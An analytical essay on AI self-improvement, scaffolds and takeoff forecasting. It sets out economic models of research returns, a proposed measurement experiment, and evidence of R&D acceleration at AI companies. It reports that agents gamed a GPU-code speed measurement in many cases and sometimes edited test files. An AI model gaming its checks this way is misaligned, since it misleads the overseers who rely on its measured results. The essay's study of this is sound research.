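A scaffold can work well with a new model and still add nothing. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared scaffolds for machine-learning contests using the same models, hardware and 24-hour limit. By far the largest improvement came from giving the model direct access to files and a shell instead of asking it for code in a chat. Once it had that access, search trees, sub-agents and parallel copies brought no significant further gain.

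The simplest agent worked in one long session with a few basic tools. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, it earned medals in 62.5% of contests, compared with 47.1% for the best specialised scaffold. A specialised scaffold did better on average only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and the confidence intervals for those medal rates overlapped.

The comparison held time constant, but the costs differed. The simple agent sent its whole history again at every turn, so its model calls cost about $12 per run, compared with $2 for AiScientist, one of the specialised scaffolds. Hardware added $24 to $85 to each run, so the simple agent cost 12% to 39% more in total. A scaffold can therefore make research somewhat cheaper even if it doesn't raise the score.

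*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why gains vanish. Yang and colleagues evolved scaffolds for three models in eight programming languages. Most of the gains came from preventing mistakes that the model already knew how to avoid, such as submitting code that didn't compile or editing the test files. Where a model rarely made such mistakes, as with GPT-5-mini in every language and all three models in Python, the gain was close to zero. By contrast, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench came entirely from Python tasks, with a similarly bare starting agent but an older model. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues ran only three rounds of changes, but it suggests that newer models already do some of what the earlier run added to its scaffold.

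Human work on scaffolds may have had low returns too. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Brilliantov et al., 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code, all with the same model, and found no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench. The test used only 50 tasks, with two runs of each, so it could have missed a gain of a few points.

*TransHarness* (2026), however, reports gains for several strong models, including in mature scaffolds, after evolving scaffold changes on tasks that differed from the final benchmarks. Its scaffolds set records on two of those benchmarks. Scaffold research therefore still seems able to help strong models, but each gain may not last long. If each model generation brings a scaffold that doubles research efficiency, but the next model makes that scaffold redundant, then after five generations scaffolding still only doubles efficiency,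 whereas accumulated gains would have multiplied it by 32.

### Runs that change the model

If a new model makes a scaffold redundant because it learned the scaffold's methods in training, the scaffold research has contributed to the model. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) describes one way this can happen. A better scaffold produces better records of completed work, and developers can train the next model on them. *Harness-S* (2026) applies a version of this idea. When the basic agent fails and a variant scaffold succeeds, training transfers the successful behaviour into the model's weights. The training algorithm and the set of scaffolds stay fixed, so the run improves the model but not the method used to train it.

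*SIA* (2026) has an agent rewrite the scaffold until the gains level off, then updates the model's weights with reinforcement learning. The late records in CoEvoBench's longest run came from a similar combination.

*CoTrace* (2026) measured how much the gains from such joint training depend on keeping the model and scaffold together. The training improved results on one benchmark by 10 and 12 tasks, but on another, with a standard scaffold, the differences were within the normal variation between trials. One trained version of the model solved 24.7% of a set of SWE-bench tasks in a simple outside scaffold and 35.0% in the scaffold developed alongside it. Many of the failures in the outside scaffold occurred because the agent never submitted a change, which happened 155 times, compared with 64 in its own scaffold. Changing the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a generally better model.

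Changes to training code could have a more lasting effect, because every later model could benefit from them. The NanoGPT speedrun measures such changes, but the model it trains is far too small to do research. *NeoHorse-1* (2026) mentions AI4AI-Bench, a test closer to what takeoff models assume. This benchmark examines whether agents can change a training algorithm so that later runs keep the improvement.

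### Narrow acceleration

Even if better scaffolds did lead to better models, the improvement might be confined to a few skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability needed to improve algorithms from the broad capability that matters to the rest of the economy. Research can accelerate through the narrow kind alone. For broad capability to accelerate as well, their condition is

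(1 − β) + λpq + d > 1

where p and q now refer to narrow capability. The new term d is the percentage change in the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency when efficiency rises by 1%. It is negative if further gains in efficiency do less and less for broad capability.

Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2 and d is −0.3. Each doubling of efficiency then makes efficiency grow 15% faster but reduces its effect on broad capability by 19%. Broad capability therefore grows about 7% more slowly with each doubling, while AI research keeps accelerating.

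Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. They expect it mainly in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while a shortage of data could hold back other skills. Self-improvement runs rely on automatic scores, so they mostly measure progress in such easily checked work. Progress could still spread to other skills, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to learn from much less data.

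### Growth spurts

AI research might also accelerate for a while and then stall because AI improves only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that are both necessary and whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and A is the efficiency of the whole. The table below shows the results if the processes start out equal and AI can improve only A₂. The last column assumes that a self-improvement run has measured an r of 2 for the second process.

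| Improvement in A₂ | Improvement in A | Second process's share of cost | r for the whole system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2-fold | 1.33-fold | 33% | 0.67 |
| 4-fold | 1.60-fold | 20% | 0.40 |
| 8-fold | 1.78-fold | 11% | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 2-fold | 0% | 0 |

Unlimited improvement of the second process only doubles A, because the first still takes half of the original compute. This limit depends on the second process's initial share of the cost. It would be tenfold if that share were 90%, and 1.11-fold if it were 10%. A run confined to the second process would still give an r of 2 while the returns for the whole system fell towards zero. Progress would pick up again only if AI or people improved the first process.

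The equation may not describe a scaffold and a model well. If their efficiencies multiply, as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result loosely suggests, doubling the scaffold's efficiency always doubles the combined efficiency, even if the model lags far behind. But Yang and colleagues found that scaffolds mostly help a model do what it already can, which implies a limit on how much they can improve any given model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that rapid growth can also end because there is little room left for improvement. For example, low-level code that runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

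### Gains that depend on scale

Experiments on small models raise a similar problem. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues showed that the gain from an algorithmic improvement can depend on scale, although most estimates of algorithmic progress assume it is the same factor at every scale. They estimated the pretraining growth rates given earlier, 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

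To show why this matters for takeoff, Cunningham and colleagues compare two equations for capability C, in which T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

In the first equation, better algorithms always help. The second is an extreme case in which they help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. In the second equation, with T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. With A at 1,000, doubling compute would quadruple capability. If reality is closer to the second equation, past algorithmic progress was fast partly because compute was growing, and algorithmic progress would slow down in an intelligence explosion with fixed compute.

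Results from small models can therefore understate progress by missing changes that help only in large models, or overstate it by including tricks that work only in small ones. Scaffold experiments with a cheap model carry a similar risk, because they might lead to rejecting a tool that only a stronger model could use well and keeping a fix for a mistake that a stronger model would never make.

Scale dependence also weakens the estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 6.5%. That figure comes from the effect of training compute, and better algorithms may not have the same effect.

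Still, the historical pattern may partly reflect what companies chose to look for. While compute was growing quickly, they had little reason to search for algorithms that made the most of a fixed amount. Academic laboratories with less compute already do some of this work. Cunningham and colleagues argue that an AI system working with fixed compute might search for such algorithms too, so rapid self-improvement could be possible.

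### The scaffold as part of the research system

The best argument for taking scaffold gains seriously is that the scaffold is part of the system that does the research. The final AIDE² agent achieved more than the original on the same budget, and developers can deploy such a scaffold without waiting months for a new model. Even the results of Brilliantov and colleagues partly support this argument, because access to files and a shell is a feature of the scaffold.

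Cunningham and colleagues include a feedback loop of this kind in an extended version of their model. More capable AI makes it cheaper to run AI researchers, and the extra research then improves training. This loop adds to the main one, in which better training produces more capable AI, so it can push the total past the threshold when the main loop falls short. In a simple case, where β is 1 and both kinds of research respond to their inputs in the same way, their condition reduces to

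M + s > 1

M, the strength of the main loop, equals r × p × q. The elasticity s is the percentage by which research speeds up when AI researchers become 1% more efficient to run.

The previous section estimated M at about 0.6, based on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. Growth would then accelerate if s were above 0.4. With λ at 1, that would require the company to spend more than 40% of its research budget on running AI. The engineers' estimate probably includes some benefit from better scaffolds, in which case M is lower and the required share is higher.

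Cunningham and colleagues think this second loop is currently weak, because the returns to agents in METR's speedrun experiment flattened after a few thousand dollars of spending. If s fell to zero, scaffolds could keep improving at an accelerating pace without speeding up research on training.

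## Designing an experiment that could change a takeoff forecast

A forecaster needs to know how much parallel work helps, how fast improvements get harder to find, and whether an improved agent is better at finding them. A self-improvement run combines these effects, but an experiment could separate them by having several improvers work on the same agent, with several budgets.

### One starting agent, several improvers

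The experimenters would begin with a research agent whose development they had fully logged, including failed versions and preliminary runs. Suppose this work cost $20,000. They would then let the agent improve itself and keep two of its descendants. The original and these two descendants would serve as the improvers, and each would get a fresh copy of the original agent to improve. The improver's own code and language model would stay frozen so that it couldn't get better during the test.

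Budgets of $20,000, $60,000 and $140,000 would raise the total effort spent on the agent to two, four and eight times its starting level. The experimenters would measure output as the cost, at constant prices, of reaching a fixed score on held-out tasks.

Held-out tasks matter because an agent can raise the score it sees without doing better work. Srikanth and colleagues had their AIDE² agents speed up low-level GPU code, then put the code into real training programs to see if it was still faster. By this test, the original agent had gamed the speed measurement in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%. The visible speed measurement alone would not have revealed this difference.

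| Comparison | What stays the same | What it identifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One branch or four | Improver, number of rounds | λ |
| Small or large budget | Improver, number of branches | 1/β, which gives r when multiplied by λ |
| Original improver or a descendant | Budget, calendar time | Feedback |

Suppose comparing one branch with four gives a λ of 0.6. If each doubling of total effort produces 0.83 doublings of efficiency, then β is 1.2 and r is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5.

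With these values, the original improver needs about $26,000 to double the agent's efficiency and another $60,000 to double it again. Suppose a descendant that is twice as efficient as the original achieves the first doubling for $18,000, which makes it 1.4 times as productive. If that advantage lasts, the descendant could achieve the second doubling for about $42,000. This is still 1.6 times the original improver's cost for the first doubling, so progress slows despite the feedback.

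The simplest version of the Jones model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which at a λ of 0.6 would make research 1.5 times as fast. Comparing the improvers measures this speedup instead of assuming it, and would find a factor of 1.4, or 0.5 doublings. Dividing 0.5 by β gives about 0.4, the small-scale equivalent of the product r × p × q, which has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. Testing the second descendant would show whether the feedback continues or was a one-time gain.

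The ignition test made a similar comparison, but with one budget and only three runs per improver. Five runs for each of three improvers at the largest budget would cost $2.1 million, not including the tests with four branches. Checkpoints from these runs could replace separate runs at the smaller budgets, although an agent that knew it had less money might have planned differently. Spending $2.1 million is expensive for a university but not for an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on AI use inside the company, reports that the 90th percentile of daily spending on coding agents among its research staff was more than $7,000. At $7,000 a day, one researcher would spend $2.1 million in 300 days.

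### Separating labour from compute

The r measured from these budgets needs to be adjusted before it is used in a takeoff forecast. Davidson and Houlden define r as λα/β, holding compute for experiments fixed, where α is the weight of thinking in research. A larger budget in the experiment allows both more thinking and more tests, so the experiment measures λ/β. Their median α is 0.5, so a measured r of 0.5 would become 0.25 in their forecast.

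The experimenters could measure the version used in the forecast directly by increasing the budget for model calls but not for tests. Ho and Whitfill propose a related trial that would randomly assign compute budgets to human researchers and compare how much each group innovates. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute across teams at AI companies. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and propose replacing human labour with AI labour to reduce the cost. A self-improvement experiment could use this design by randomly assigning each run normal or doubled spending on each input.

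An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Suppose a manager answers 20%, 25% and 50%. Doubling both inputs then multiplies progress by 1.5, which gives a λ of 0.58. Doubling only the researchers produces 45% of that increase in log terms, so α is 0.45. If the manager had instead answered 70% for doubling both inputs, the gain would exceed the 50% obtained by compounding the separate gains, a sign that labour and compute substitute poorly for each other.

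But such answers may be unreliable. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR suspects they were thinking of earlier findings of a gap between how much people think AI helps them and how much it does.

Ho and Whitfill also called for an experiment to test whether improvements found with small models work in large ones. If a change halves the compute needed to train a small model but saves only 10% on a large one, it is worth one doubling of efficiency at the small scale but only 0.15 at the large scale, and the estimate of r falls in proportion. A second experiment they called for would control both the algorithm and the training data to find out how much software progress comes from better data. Ho and Whitfill would consider an intelligence explosion less likely if most progress came from data. Cunningham and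 colleagues are less sure, because AI might automate the production of some kinds of training data.

AI companies already have some of the missing numbers, so those don't require an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like companies to publish, along with studies that would fill the remaining gaps.

| Factor | Requested data and studies |
| --- | --- |
| r, the returns to research | Training compute of models since 2024; yearly research spending on staff, experiments and running AI; an index of input prices |
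| p, the effect of capability on research effort | Spending on running AI for research; a randomised trial of the productivity gained from a more capable model |
| q, the effect of efficiency on capability | Gains in algorithmic efficiency measured at several model sizes |

Spending on running AI for research affects two of the three factors: how fast research effort grows and how much a more capable model adds to it.

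### How much a result should count

Suppose an experiment with fixed compute for tests finds an r of 0.5. How much this should change a forecast depends on how likely the forecaster thought it was, before the experiment, that r exceeds 1, and on how large the measurement error could be.

Davidson and Houlden treat 0.4 and 3.6 as hard limits on r, not as the ends of a 95% interval. They assume the logarithm of r is uniformly distributed between those limits, which gives about a 58% chance that r exceeds 1. A log-normal distribution with the same median of 1.2 and 95% of its probability between 0.4 and 3.6 gives a 63% chance. The log-normal is easier to update because the logarithm of r is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.56.

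If the error in the measured ln r is also normal, with standard deviation s, Bayes' rule gives the measurement a weight of

w = 0.56² / (0.56² + s²)

The new mean is 0.18 + w(ln 0.5 − 0.18), and the new standard deviation is 0.56 √(1 − w).

With s = 1.5, the measurement is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.5 in either direction, so it gets a weight of only 0.12, and a measurement of 0.5 lowers the median r from 1.2 to 1.08. With s = 0.4, the typical error is a factor of 1.5, the weight is 0.66, and the same measurement lowers the median to 0.67. The table gives the chance that r exceeds 1 before and after this measurement.

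| | Log-normal prior | Davidson and Houlden's prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the experiment | 63% | 58% |
| After a measurement with s = 1.5 | 56% | 49% |
| After a measurement with s = 0.4 | 11% | 6% |

A rough calculation suggests that a standard deviation of 1.5 in ln r is realistic for a run like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The choice of starting stock changed that run's r by a factor of 46, and the choice of output measure changed it by a factor of 3. Treated as 95% ranges, these give standard deviations of 0.98 and 0.28. The variances of independent errors add, so the combined standard deviation is about 1.0. Adding an error of 1.1 for the step from scaffolds to whole AI systems, which is a guess, would bring the total to 1.5.

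Good records and a cost-based measure of output could remove most of the first two errors, but not the third. If those two errors and random variation together contributed only 0.3, the total error would still be about 1.1, and a measured r of 0.5 would lower the probability that r is above 1 from 63% to only about 51%. Reaching a total error of 0.4 would also require testing whether the improvements carry over to training large models.

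Repeating the experiment doesn't remove errors of conversion. With n runs, the total error is

s = √(c² + d²/n)

where c is the error of conversion, which all runs share, and d is the chance variation between runs. If c is 1.41 and d is 0.5, a single run has a total error of 1.5. A hundred runs reduce it only to 1.42, and the chance that r exceeds 1 changes from 56% to 55%.

For example, suppose the records missed half of the earlier work, so the true starting stock was $40,000 rather than $20,000. The $140,000 budget would then have raised total effort 4.5-fold instead of 8-fold, or 2.2 doublings instead of 3. Every run would understate r by 28%, and so would their average. Starting from several different agents, each with its own records, would help more than repeating runs from the same agent, because mistakes in separate records could partly cancel out. Testing the improvements at several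 model sizes would reduce the error of transfer, but repeating the test at one size would not.

A precise measurement of r could change the predicted speed of a takeoff as well as the predicted chance of acceleration. In Davidson and Houlden's model, full automation at first makes software progress about eight times as fast as the recent rate. If r stayed at 1, that pace would continue, and the first year would bring eight years of software progress. They count this as four years of overall AI progress, since software has accounted for about half of overall progress. If r were 0.5 and their other median values held, the first year would bring only about 2.6 years of software progress, or 1.3 years of overall progress, even without a ceiling on efficiency.

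Measuring λ would also help to estimate the initial jump. One of Davidson and Houlden's methods gives a 15-fold jump, assuming that λ is 0.6 and that AI replaces each researcher with 30 copies that each think 30 times as fast. If λ were 0.4, the jump would be about 11-fold.

### Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies can observe the research that takeoff forecasts are about, so they don't need to extrapolate from a small experiment. But many inputs to that research change at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

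The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and examining internal data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports their estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

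This is strong evidence that AI progress at Anthropic has sped up, but it doesn't determine r. Suppose algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year and training compute growing 4.5-fold, both close to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If compute kept growing at that rate, a 1.9-fold speed-up would require efficiency to grow about 31-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort would give an r of 1 if research effort had also grown 31-fold, and 3.1 if it had only tripled. The method also assumes steady growth, which an acceleration violates. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the speed-up implies efficiency growth of 4-fold to 400-fold a year.

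Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. This suggests that AI had not yet contributed enough to speed up progress. It may still have contributed something, because steady progress in the Jones model requires ever more research effort, and some of the increase could have come from AI.

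OpenAI's measurements bear more directly on p, the effect of greater capability on research effort. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of the coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

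The weakest tasks can limit the overall gain. Suppose researchers split their time equally between checking training runs and writing inference code, and every task an agent completes takes no human time. If agents complete 79% of the checking tasks and 25% of the coding tasks, people would still do 48% of the work, so research would go about twice as fast. Even if agents completed every checking task, research would go only 2.7 times as fast.

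Success rates also leave out the help that agents need. OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio helps measure the growth of AI labour, which is one part of research effort, but an agent's workday may not be worth a person's. The number of experiments per researcher had also reached a record, but available compute had grown too, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such metrics.

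The November report counts experiments, lines of code and a capability index as outputs. For estimating r, only the index measures output. The other two measure research activity, and converting them into progress requires further assumptions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, attempted such a conversion using Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

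*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that could provide much of what is missing. Headcount, the distribution of compute and the share of research spending that goes to capital would help measure research effort. Randomised trials comparing people with AI would help estimate p, but take more work. The paper also suggests that companies report some of these figures to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as industry totals. This could make available data that companies would otherwise redact.

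| Evidence | What it informs |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's task success rates, Kwa's estimate, randomised trials | p |
| OpenAI's agent-workdays; company data on headcount, compute and spending | Growth of research effort, needed for r |
| Capability indices at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Overall pace of progress |

None of this evidence measures q, for which companies would have to test algorithmic improvements at several scales.

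Anthropic has a policy threshold for the pace of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic would cross it if progress reached twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI were a plausible cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. But the initial jump from automation could be enough to cross the threshold even if r were well below 1.
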